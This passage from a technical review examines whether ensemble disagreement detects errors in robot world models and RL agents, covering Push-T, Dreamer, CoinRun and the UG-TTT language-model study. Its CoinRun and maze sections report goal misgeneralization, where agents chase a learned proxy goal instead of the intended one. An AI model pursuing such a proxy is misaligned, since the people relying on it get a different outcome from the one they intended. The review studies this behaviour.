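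average of (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The left side is the members' average squared error. On the right, (f̄ − y)² is the error they share, and the average of (fᵢ − f̄)² is their disagreement. The disagreement does not depend on y, so an agent can compute it before acting, and a change in y alone does not affect it.

Suppose three networks predict that a block will slide 10, 11 and 12 pixels. If it slides 11, the shared error is 0 and the disagreement is 0.67. If the floor is slippery and the block slides 27 pixels, the shared error is 16² = 256, but the disagreement is still 0.67.

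In *Nothing to Disagree About* (December 2026), Khan and Šiljak tested a simulated robot on such a floor. Their ensemble predicts what will happen next and does not choose actions, so its members cannot vote on actions as ExpGen's do. A robot can plan with such an ensemble by predicting the results of many action sequences and picking the sequence that ends closest to its goal. Several planning methods use disagreement to decide how far to trust these predictions.

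### Three predictors and a probe

In the Push-T task, a simulated arm with a round tip pushes a T-shaped block. The predictors follow the DINO-WM design. A large image network with fixed weights turns each camera frame into features, a long list of numbers. A smaller network, the predictor, takes the features of the last three frames, the arm's position and velocity, and the next action, and predicts the features of the next frame. It is not given the block's position or velocity, so it has to infer them from the images.

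Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on resampled sets of recorded episodes. They could run only about 5% of the training steps used for the published DINO-WM model, and their predictors' errors on new data were more than twice as large as that model's. They therefore used the published model to repeat the tests that explain their main result.

An error in features has no physical unit, so the researchers trained another small network, the probe, to estimate the block's position from the features. The physical error is the distance between the position the probe estimates from the predicted features and the true position in the simulator. They report it in pixels, in a frame 512 pixels wide where the block is 120 pixels across.

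The probe was off by about 4.8 pixels in the main experiments, where the typical physical error was only 7.9 pixels. To keep this from distorting the results, the researchers compared 200 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair began from the same state and used the same actions, but something changed midway through one of them. They report how much each quantity grew or shrank relative to the unchanged run. Correcting for the probe's error made the main effect larger.

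### What changed and what did not

The table shows the results for predictions one step ahead, made from the last three real frames. A value of 1 means no change.

| Change during the run | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Contact between arm and block becomes rough | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Unseen shove moves the block 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Lighting changes | 1.04 | 1.13 |

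On the slippery floor, the predictors' error was almost three times as large, but they disagreed less. The lighting change did not affect the block's motion, and the 1.04 comes from the probe misreading the relit image. Yet the lighting change raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did.

The figure of 1.00 for the shove follows from the design of the test. The block had already moved at that step, but the predictors had not yet received a frame showing it, so nothing computed from their inputs could have reflected the move. The result two steps later is stronger evidence, because the frames by then showed the displaced block and disagreement had fallen to 0.74.

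Khan and Šiljak also set an alarm on disagreement that went off in 5% of unchanged runs. It went off in only 2% of runs with a slippery floor and 3% of runs with a shove, so a robot relying on it would have received fewer warnings after the change than before.

Disagreement partly tracked how far the block moved, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (1 would mean that the two always rank steps in the same order, and 0 that they are unrelated). On the slippery floor the block moved almost twice as far, so disagreement should have risen. When the researchers compared only steps on which the block moved equally far, disagreement fell in all five groups, to between 0.55 and 0.86.

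Under normal conditions, disagreement was a useful signal. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, or 0.41 with the block's movement held fixed. But a planner has to predict many steps ahead, using each prediction as the input for the next, and by the fifteenth step the correlation had dropped to 0.22. Pooling all the steps of a run hides much of this decline, because error and disagreement both grow with time. In the pooled data, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

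### Why more diversity would not help

The response may have been missing because the features didn't show that the floor had changed, or because the predictors didn't use what the features showed. To check the features, Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier to tell three frames from a slippery floor apart from the same frames on a normal one. It ranked the slippery frames higher 77% of the time, where 50% would be chance, so the features did contain evidence of the slippery floor. For rough contact the figure was only 60%, so the features were also part of the problem there.

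They then altered the frames that the predictors received. In one test, they replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. On the slippery floor, the block had typically travelled 46 pixels over those three frames. Yet the published model's error fell by 2.5%, and the errors of the three new predictors rose by less than 3%. In another test, they replaced the earlier frames with frames from a different run, and errors rose by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore use what the earlier frames contain, but make almost no use of how the block moved between them.

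The three predictors make the same mistake because of their training data. In the recordings, the block moved only while the arm was touching it, and friction never varied. The current frame and the next action were almost enough to predict the next frame, so the predictors gained little from learning to infer the block's motion. On a slippery floor, the block keeps sliding after the arm lets go, and none of the predictors predicts this.

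Developers usually try to improve an ensemble by making its members more varied, for example with different random starting weights. Khan and Šiljak argue that this changes how the members extrapolate from the information they use. If no member uses the block's motion, their disagreement cannot reflect uncertainty about it. They did not test this by training a more varied ensemble, but they list that experiment as a next step. Members built on different image networks might differ in more useful ways.

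Training on floors with different friction would probably solve this case. But a robot may also meet a heavier block or a worn gripper, and training doesn't push the predictors to learn about properties that stay constant. The researchers suggest predictors that infer such properties from recent experience. Rapid motor adaptation, a method for legged robots, estimates friction and load this way from about half a second of movement. Nobody has yet shown that this approach would restore a useful disagreement signal here.

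### Comparing predictions with what happened

After each step, the researchers compared the predicted features with those of the actual frame. This observed prediction error did increase, by a factor of 2.08 on the slippery floor and 5.08 at the moment of the shove. An alarm based on it went off in 85% of the runs with a shove, compared with 6% for an alarm based on disagreement.

The observed error is calculated from the actual outcome y, so it also reflects mistakes that all members share. The same is true of the best detector in the moon-lander tests of Mittag and colleagues.

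The robot can measure this error only after it has acted, so the error cannot help it choose among imagined futures or avoid a first step into lava. Push-T is also deterministic, so every surprise is a sign that the model is wrong. In a noisier world, chance alone would also raise the observed error, as it does for an agent watching a noisy TV. Khan and Šiljak did not test random environments, and they studied one task with three predictors.

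### Other models with the same weakness

Imagined runs can go wrong in a different way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the world model behind Dreamer, a system that trains its policy largely on imagined experience. They trained five networks to predict the model's next internal state on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run, and then let the model imagine 50 steps.

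When the imagined run began in a familiar state, disagreement stayed low while the gap between the imagined and true body positions kept growing. When it began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the same low level, and the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues conclude that the imagined run drifts back towards situations common in training. The five networks agree there, but the real robot would be in a different situation. The model also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because a trained robot does well in most familiar states.

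They had picked the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so some of the drop in disagreement was to be expected. Their evidence for the drift itself comes from two-dimensional maps of the internal states, which they describe as observations, not definitive findings. In the Push-T study, disagreement instead rose steadily over 50 steps, but it still ranked the errors poorly.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors on a task of controlling a simulated running cheetah. Like those for Push-T, the predictors were built on a fixed DINOv2 image network. The rank correlation between their disagreement and the error in features was 0.68 with actions from a trained policy, but 0.03 with random actions. The correlation also weakened when the starting situation was unfamiliar, so disagreement was a worse guide to error where the predictors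 had less experience.

For two other designs, Vakalis found correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 between disagreement and error. Adding a measure of how unfamiliar the situation was had improved the ranking of errors for the five DINOv2 predictors, but it made the ranking slightly worse for both of these designs. Vakalis therefore recommends disagreement alone as the default for ranking errors.

These correlations concern errors in the model's predicted features, which can differ from physical errors. In three models that Vakalis tested on the cheetah, the predicted change in features pointed in nearly the right direction overall, but the part that determined the cheetah's speed was nearly unrelated to the true change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. An ensemble could rank feature errors well and still miss an error like this. In the Push-T study too, disagreement ranked feature errors far better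 than physical errors.

Members can also all miss the same thing because of what they learn to predict. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, trained a simulated driver with help from a teacher that could see every car. The driver was supposed to rely more on the teacher when five networks disagreed about what it would see next. In the hardest setting, each nearby car was hidden half the time, and a hidden car appeared as zeros in both the networks' inputs and the data they learned to predict. The networks soon agreed, and the teacher's influence fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. A fixed schedule that gradually reduced the teacher's influence, with no ensemble, scored 116.5 on average, while the disagreement-based version scored 89.2. Haklidir proposes training the networks to predict the complete scene, including hidden cars, but did not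 test this.

### The moved coin

Policies can share mistakes about their goal. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on such levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In training, running to that end had always led to the coin, so either goal earned the same reward.

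Training on more levels of the same kind does not solve the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels and tested it on 50,000 with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, often because the coin lay in its path. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%.

No published experiment appears to have measured how much an ensemble of such agents disagrees when the coin is moved. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across random starting points, so ten agents would probably all vote to run past the coin. An agent using a vote like ExpGen's would then follow them without exploring, however much agreement it required. Value estimates would probably not help either, because in the agent that Langosco and colleagues examined, the value function's forecasts were about the same whether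 or not a coin was visible.

The closest test is in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, where a single agent asked for help mostly at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin on the way. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels and found no significant difference between them. Asking for help at random, equally often, did significantly better than all five, probably because some of the help came before the agent had passed the coin.

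They then trained two controllers in the test levels to decide when to ask. The controller that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The controller that received only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's features therefore do not seem to represent the coin at all. If the other members of an ensemble had the same gap, they would have no basis for disagreeing about the coin, just as the Push-T predictors had no basis for disagreeing about the floor.

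An ensemble of agents might still disagree at the far wall, where the expected coin is missing. Exploring there probably wouldn't help ExpGen much, since its exploration policy isn't rewarded for picking up coins and its reward-seeking policies have learned to run right.

Agents that differ only in their random seed can learn different goals. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to find a yellow line in small mazes, then offered each a choice between two new objects. Most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others the gem, and most still moved through the maze competently. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and the researchers attribute the split to which of those two colours each agent had learned to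 look for.

If half of all such agents preferred each object, and the objects lay in different directions, the members' votes would split like ten coin tosses. A vote with k = 8 would usually fail and reveal the ambiguity, but one with k = 6 would usually pass, and the agent would follow the majority. A rare preference would hardly affect the vote. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An ensemble of ten would include such an agent about 2% of the time, and the other nine would outvote it.

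Training with different seeds therefore seems to reveal an ambiguity when two solutions are about equally easy to learn. In CoinRun, running right is apparently much easier to learn than looking for the coin, so agents learn to run right whatever the seed. This is an inference from the two sets of experiments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer some indirect support. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, and found that a simple model could predict from an agent's training history which new objects it would choose. Members of an ensemble have the same training history, so they should tend to share preferences.

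Changing the training data works better than adding members. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more often when 2% of training levels placed it randomly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. This fix requires developers to know in advance what will vary, as with friction in Push-T.

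Armstrong and colleagues instead made the hypotheses differ on purpose. Their company's algorithm took unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two reward functions that both fitted the training levels, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin. An agent trained on the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of new levels. When a person looked at an example image for each function and picked the right one, the figure rose to 71.7%. The method needs images from the changed levels before the agent is tested, which a zero-shot agent like ExpGen does not have.

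## Later designs without a hard switch

ExpGen switches between its ensemble and its exploration policy using a vote threshold set separately for each game. When Zisselman and colleagues removed the switch and trained one policy on a mix of the two rewards, that policy did worse on new mazes. Later methods avoid the switch by averaging several copies of one agent, imitating people who had to search for the goal, or rewarding a language model for unfamiliar attempts while it trains on the problem it has to solve.

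### Moving exploration into training

*Explore-Go*, a method from Delft University of Technology, explores at the start of each training episode but not at test time. A separate exploration policy acts for a random number of steps, up to a fixed maximum. The learning agent takes over from there and trains only on what follows.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explain the benefit with a cross-shaped grid that has its goal in the middle. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that has learned the shortest routes always moves down on one colour and left on another, so it can choose its move by colour and may fail on a fifth colour. If it first wanders for a few steps, it meets every arm in every colour, and colour no longer predicts the right move. In their test, PPO solved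 all four training levels but did poorly on a new colour, while PPO with Explore-Go did well on both.

More exploration in training is not always better. On Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by narrow doorways, DQN agents that kept exploring throughout training visited more of the grid than the Explore-Go agent but did worse on new layouts. They had learned inaccurate values for many of the places they explored, because they seldom continued from there with the actions they rated best. Explore-Go avoids this by treating each explored place as the start of an ordinary episode.

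The Procgen results were mixed. *Explore-Go* reports five runs for each game, with up to 200 exploratory steps per episode. Compared with PPO, scores on new levels looked better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja, and about the same in the other eleven games. Those eleven include Maze, Heist and Jumper, where exploring at test time helped ExpGen. The researchers suspect that their exploration policy explored poorly, and they did not try one like ExpGen's.

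Weltevrede and colleagues describe ExpGen's agent as moving at test time towards states where it can confidently solve the level. Explore-Go instead increases the number of such states during training. They did not compare the two methods experimentally.

### Averaging copies of one agent

An agent trained with Explore-Go is the starting point for Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They copy it into several new networks, a technique known as distillation:

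1. The trained agent, called the teacher, plays the training levels, and the researchers record the states it meets.
2. For each state, they note the probability that the teacher gives to each action.
3. A new network with random weights learns to output the same probabilities. They repeat this with other random weights to get more copies.
4. At test time, the agent averages the copies' probabilities and takes the most probable action.

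All copies learn the same answers on the recorded states but extrapolate differently to new states. Averaging cancels the part of their errors that comes from the random starting weights. By the algebra in the previous section, this lowers the squared error by exactly the copies' disagreement and leaves the error they share. Unlike ExpGen, this design doesn't use disagreement as a warning.

The researchers prove a bound for a simplified case in which new levels are rotated versions of the training levels and the teacher plays the training levels perfectly. With high probability, the student's return falls short of the best possible return by at most

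c × (κA + B/√N)

where N is the number of copies, κ measures how far a new level can be from the nearest training level, and c, A and B are constants that depend on the environment and the networks. More copies shrink only the second term, and more varied training data shrinks the first.

The paper's main example is a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, with its shoulder somewhere on a circle around the target. In training the shoulder appears at two, four or eight evenly spaced positions, and in testing it can be anywhere on the circle. κ is easy to calculate because two rotations that differ by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart in the distance measure it uses. The score on training positions was about 1.17 throughout.

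| Training positions | Copies averaged | Largest angle to a training position | κ | Score on new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 10 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.98 |

With four training positions, a single copy scored 0.39 lower on new positions than on those. Averaging 100 copies cut this gap to 0.19, about half. If the gap followed the second term alone, it would have fallen to a tenth. Doubling the number of training positions cut the gap more than averaging 100 copies did, to 0.05.

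Data can sometimes become more varied without new levels. In a harder version, the arm's starting pose also varied between levels, and a single copy scored 0.39 on new levels. When the teacher also played the same four shoulder positions from extra starting poses, the score rose to 0.48 or 0.49, depending on how the researchers chose the poses.

The proof relies on assumptions that rarely hold in games. It assumes that small differences in state or action do not grow much from one step to the next, but one wrong turn in a maze can lead somewhere very different. It also assumes infinitely wide networks. The researchers therefore tested the idea on Four Rooms, which breaks most of the assumptions. The teacher trained on 200 layouts and scored 0.92 on them and 0.74 on new ones, where 1 means reaching the goal every time. The researchers recorded states for the copies from the teacher's ordinary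 play, from teacher play that began after up to 50 exploratory steps, and from an equal mix of teacher play and pure exploration.

Both of the more varied sets beat the teacher's ordinary play, and the average of ten copies beat a single copy on every set. On one set, a single copy scored 0.72 and the average of ten scored 0.84. The average therefore failed on about 16% of new layouts, compared with 26% for the teacher.

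The mixed set worked only because the copies learned what the teacher would have done in each state. When the researchers trained networks on the recorded actions instead, the mixed set did considerably worse, because half of those actions came from a policy that never reaches the goal.

Averaged copies take much less time and data to train than separate agents. The teacher trained for 8 million steps, and recording the states took about 12% more steps. On one graphics processor, the teacher took about two hours and each copy about ten minutes, so an ensemble of ten takes about 3 hours 40 minutes. Ten separately trained teachers would take about 20 hours and 80 million steps. At test time, both ensembles need similar amounts of computation, since all ten networks must process every state.

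Without a switch there is no threshold to tune, and the agent never makes a detour or explores near a hazard. But the agent has no way to respond when it is wrong. In Four Rooms it sees the whole grid, has no memory of its earlier moves and always takes the most probable action. If it returns to a state, it will repeat what it did there, like the agent in the image-guessing game that gives the same wrong answer 20 times.

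Weltevrede and colleagues did not compare their method with ExpGen or test it on Procgen. The two methods could be combined by using ten copies of one agent as ExpGen's voters, which would cut the voters' training from 250 million steps to about 28 million. But the copies would all learn the same teacher's mistakes, so they might agree too often.

### Demonstrators who cannot see the goal

Averaging does not give an agent a way to search. The "blindfolded expert" method from ExpGen's research group trains a network to search by copying the players described earlier who saw only part of the level. The network needs a memory because the search depends on where the player has already been.

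Zisselman and colleagues masked all of the screen except a circle, which was one eighth of the screen's width in Maze and one sixth in Heist. A player who sees only this circle has to wander until the cheese comes into view and can then walk straight to it. So the behaviour that the network copies already includes a switch from searching to finishing, whereas ExpGen needs its ensemble to make that switch at test time.

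They also prove a bound on how well such a network does on new levels. Its return, averaged over all levels, falls short of the best possible return by at most (leaving out constant factors)

RH × [ E₁ + E₂ + √(I·a·log(a/δ)/m) + log(p·m/δ)/n ]

where

- R is the largest possible return and H the number of steps in an episode;
- E₁ is how often the demonstrator departs from the best action, and E₂ how often the network fails to copy the demonstrator on the training data;
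- m is the number of levels and n the number of games recorded on each;
- a is the number of actions, p the number of different policies the network could represent, and δ sets how likely the bound is to fail;
- I is the mutual information between the level and what the demonstrator has in mind when choosing a move.

A player who sees the whole maze can plan a route that fits only that maze, so I is large. A masked player knows less about the maze and relies on habits that work in any maze, so I is smaller.

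Suppose I is 8 nats for a player with the full view and 2 for a masked one, and both play 200 levels. Then √(I/m), the part of the third term that depends on I and m, is √(8/200) = 0.2 for the first player and √(2/200) = 0.1 for the second. The player with the full view would need 800 levels to reach 0.1. Recording more games on the same 200 levels would not reduce this term, because n appears only in the last term.

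The Maze results, averaged over ten runs, fit this prediction. Three of the networks learned from human play on 100 levels. The fourth result comes from an earlier study by Mediratta and colleagues, whose network copied a trained PPO agent.

| Demonstrator | Levels | Games | Steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, full view | 100 | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| People, full view, more games | 100 | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
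| People, masked view | 100 | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |
| PPO agent | 200 | 15,385 | 1,000,000 | 4.46 |

Doubling the data from players with the full view raised the score by 0.3 points, while masking the players' view raised it by 3. Only the network trained on the masked players' data scored above 5, the score of an agent that cannot see the maze. The plot for Heist shows the same pattern.

The bound is far too loose to predict the scores. With a reward of 1 for the cheese, 500 steps, four actions, 200 levels and I = 2, the third term alone allows a shortfall of about 200, although the true shortfall can't exceed 1. The researchers also did not measure I. A masked player sees more of the maze as it searches, so masking may reduce I less than the size of the mask suggests.

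The method also worked on a real robot arm that inserts pegs into matching holes. People steered the arm by watching its wrist cameras while software hid the hole's outline from them in real time. They needed about 149 steps on average to insert a peg across the five training shapes, compared with about 72 when they could see the hole. The researchers trained networks on two to five of ten shapes and tested them 24 times on each shape. The networks that copied the masked demonstrators succeeded more often on every test set, and their lead was larger with fewer training shapes.

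In the noisy-video version of this experiment, described earlier, the robot succeeded on the two new pegs 96% and 79% of the time at the best noise level, compared with 100% and 96% when the hole was hidden. Hiding the hole also produced more varied movement than any level of noise, with a state entropy of 3.52, yet the demonstrators never failed. Heavy noise therefore probably did badly because the demonstrators could no longer complete the task, not because they explored too much. There may also have been more demonstrations with the hole hidden, so the advantage of hiding it over the best noise level is less certain.

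The finished agent is one network instead of eleven, with no threshold to set. For Maze, it trains on 103,238 steps of human play, compared with 275 million steps for all of ExpGen's networks. But the agent searches even when it could go straight to the goal. The masked players took 80% more steps than the others in Maze, whereas ExpGen's agent takes the direct route wherever its members agree. In the bound, this loss is part of E₁, which is zero if only reaching the goal counts but not if speed matters. A single network also provides no vote that could trigger a robot to stop or call a person.

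The method requires people who can solve the task without the hidden information, and a suitable mask for each task. Zisselman and colleagues note that too little masking produces no exploration and too much makes people move almost at random. They tested the method only where searching is safe, so it is unknown how well people would demonstrate a careful search near lava.

They cite ExpGen as the source of the idea but did not test their network against it. ExpGen scored 8.2 on new mazes and the masked players' network scored 6.37, but ExpGen trained on 200 levels with the game's reward, while the network trained on 100 levels with people's moves. A fair test would use the same levels for both.

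### A bonus for unfamiliar attempts

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (May 2026) uses ensemble disagreement in a different setting, where the model keeps learning at test time. A language model works on one hard problem, such as placing 26 circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It writes a program that produces a solution, and a checker scores the result. The model makes hundreds of attempts, training on the scores as it goes, and only the best attempt counts.

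An earlier test-time training system, TTT-Discover, tends to settle on one type of solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so it favours reliable attempts over risky ones that might score much higher. Uncertainty-guided test-time training (UG-TTT) adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar solutions.

The researchers keep the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, fixed and train five adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the fixed model behaves. Each round of training works as follows:

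1. The adapters take turns writing eight attempts from each of eight starting solutions, and the checker scores them.
2. All five adapters process every attempt and give probabilities for each next token.
3. For each token, the system measures the adapters' disagreement as the mutual information between the next token and the choice of adapter. It averages the highest 7% of these values into one number, U, for the attempt. The other tokens are mostly routine code on which the adapters agree.
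4. Within each group of eight, the system rescales U so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
5. It adds a multiple of the rescaled U to the attempt's advantage, which measures how well the attempt scored compared with the rest of its group. Training then makes attempts with a high total more likely.

The multiple is the average size of the advantages in the group times a coefficient. The coefficient grows as the scores in a group become more alike, which is a sign that the model is settling on one type of solution. Here is an invented group of four attempts, with two values of the coefficient:

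| Attempt | Advantage | U | Total, coefficient 0.1 | Total, coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.185 | 0.125 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.01 | −0.215 | −0.275 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.05 | −0.355 | −0.175 |

Attempt D scored worst, but it is the only one on which the adapters disagree much. With the small bonus coefficient, its total stays lowest. With the large one, its total exceeds C's, so training discourages it less. No threshold separates exploring from exploiting, and the bonus changes only what the model tends to write later.

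### Keeping the adapters apart

All five adapters train on the same attempts and become nearly identical. In trial runs, their disagreement almost vanished within two or three rounds. The training objective therefore includes a term that pushes the adapters to respond to different features of the input. For each layer, the researchers stack the adapters' input weights into one matrix and maximise the sum of its singular values, which measure how far the matrix stretches space in each of its main directions. If two adapters each have a single row of weights of length 1, the sum is 1.41 when the rows point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles.

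LEEP penalises its ensemble members for differing, while ExpGen neither encourages nor penalises differences. When a method pushes members apart, some of their disagreement may come from that push rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Four mathematical problems

The researchers compared UG-TTT with TTT-Discover on four problems, running each method once per problem for six rounds of training. Two problems concern a sequence's overlap with shifted copies of itself, and the Erdős problem concerns the smallest possible overlap between two sets. Higher scores are better. The variety column shows the entropy, in bits, of the types of correct solution at the end.

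| Problem | Best score, TTT-Discover | Best score, UG-TTT | Variety, TTT-Discover | Variety, UG-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation, upper bound | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Autocorrelation, lower bound | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 | 1.62 |

UG-TTT's best score was higher on three problems, by 0.2% to 0.4%, and slightly lower on the fourth. With one run each, differences this small could be luck. Variety improved much more. With TTT-Discover, a single type made up 82% to 93% of the correct solutions by the end, while UG-TTT kept at least three types on every problem. UG-TTT was also faster in circle packing, where it needed 384 attempts to match the best score published for TTT-Discover, which had used 25,600 attempts with the same language model.

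To find out what caused the gains, the researchers repeated the circle-packing experiment without the term that keeps the adapters apart. Disagreement fell from 0.022 to 0.0000066 nats, and the best score was 2.6302, the same as TTT-Discover's. They conclude that the bonus had vanished. The published formula does not quite support this, because the rescaling in step 4 stretches even tiny differences in U to a standard deviation of 1. If the program follows the formula, the bonus still rewarded differences in U, but these were close to noise.

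This test also doesn't show whether the bonus is needed, since five different adapters that take turns writing attempts might produce varied solutions without it. A run that keeps the adapters separate but sets the bonus to zero would distinguish the two effects. Similarly, ExpGen would need a run that explores at times unrelated to disagreement.

### A threshold that did not carry over

UG-TTT does use a hard threshold in one place, to save computation. After the model has reasoned for a set length, the system checks how much the adapters disagree and cuts the reasoning short unless the disagreement is above a threshold. It cut short 50% of attempts on the first autocorrelation problem and 56% in circle packing, where this helped the run reach TTT-Discover's best score with 25% fewer tokens.

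On the other two problems, the same rule lowered the best score, by 0.0148 on the second autocorrelation problem and 0.0017 on the Erdős problem. The first loss is almost five times UG-TTT's gain on that problem. The researchers switched the rule off for both and report that no measurement predicted where it would do harm. ExpGen has a similar difficulty because its best k differs from game to game. The bonus is less sensitive to scale because the system rescales it within each group, but it still depends on several settings that the researchers chose by rule of thumb.

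UG-TTT can use a gradual bonus because failed attempts waste only computing time. In ExpGen, the mouse gets one attempt at a maze and the networks' weights stay fixed, so a bonus that takes effect in later attempts would come too late. UG-TTT also needs a reliable checker and about 32 hours on one graphics processor for each problem, whereas ExpGen only runs its eleven networks once per step.

The UG-TTT paper compares its method with TTT-Discover but not with ExpGen, which was evaluated on different tests. A comparison would have to let ExpGen's agent retry the same level and learn from each attempt, so it would no longer measure zero-shot generalisation.
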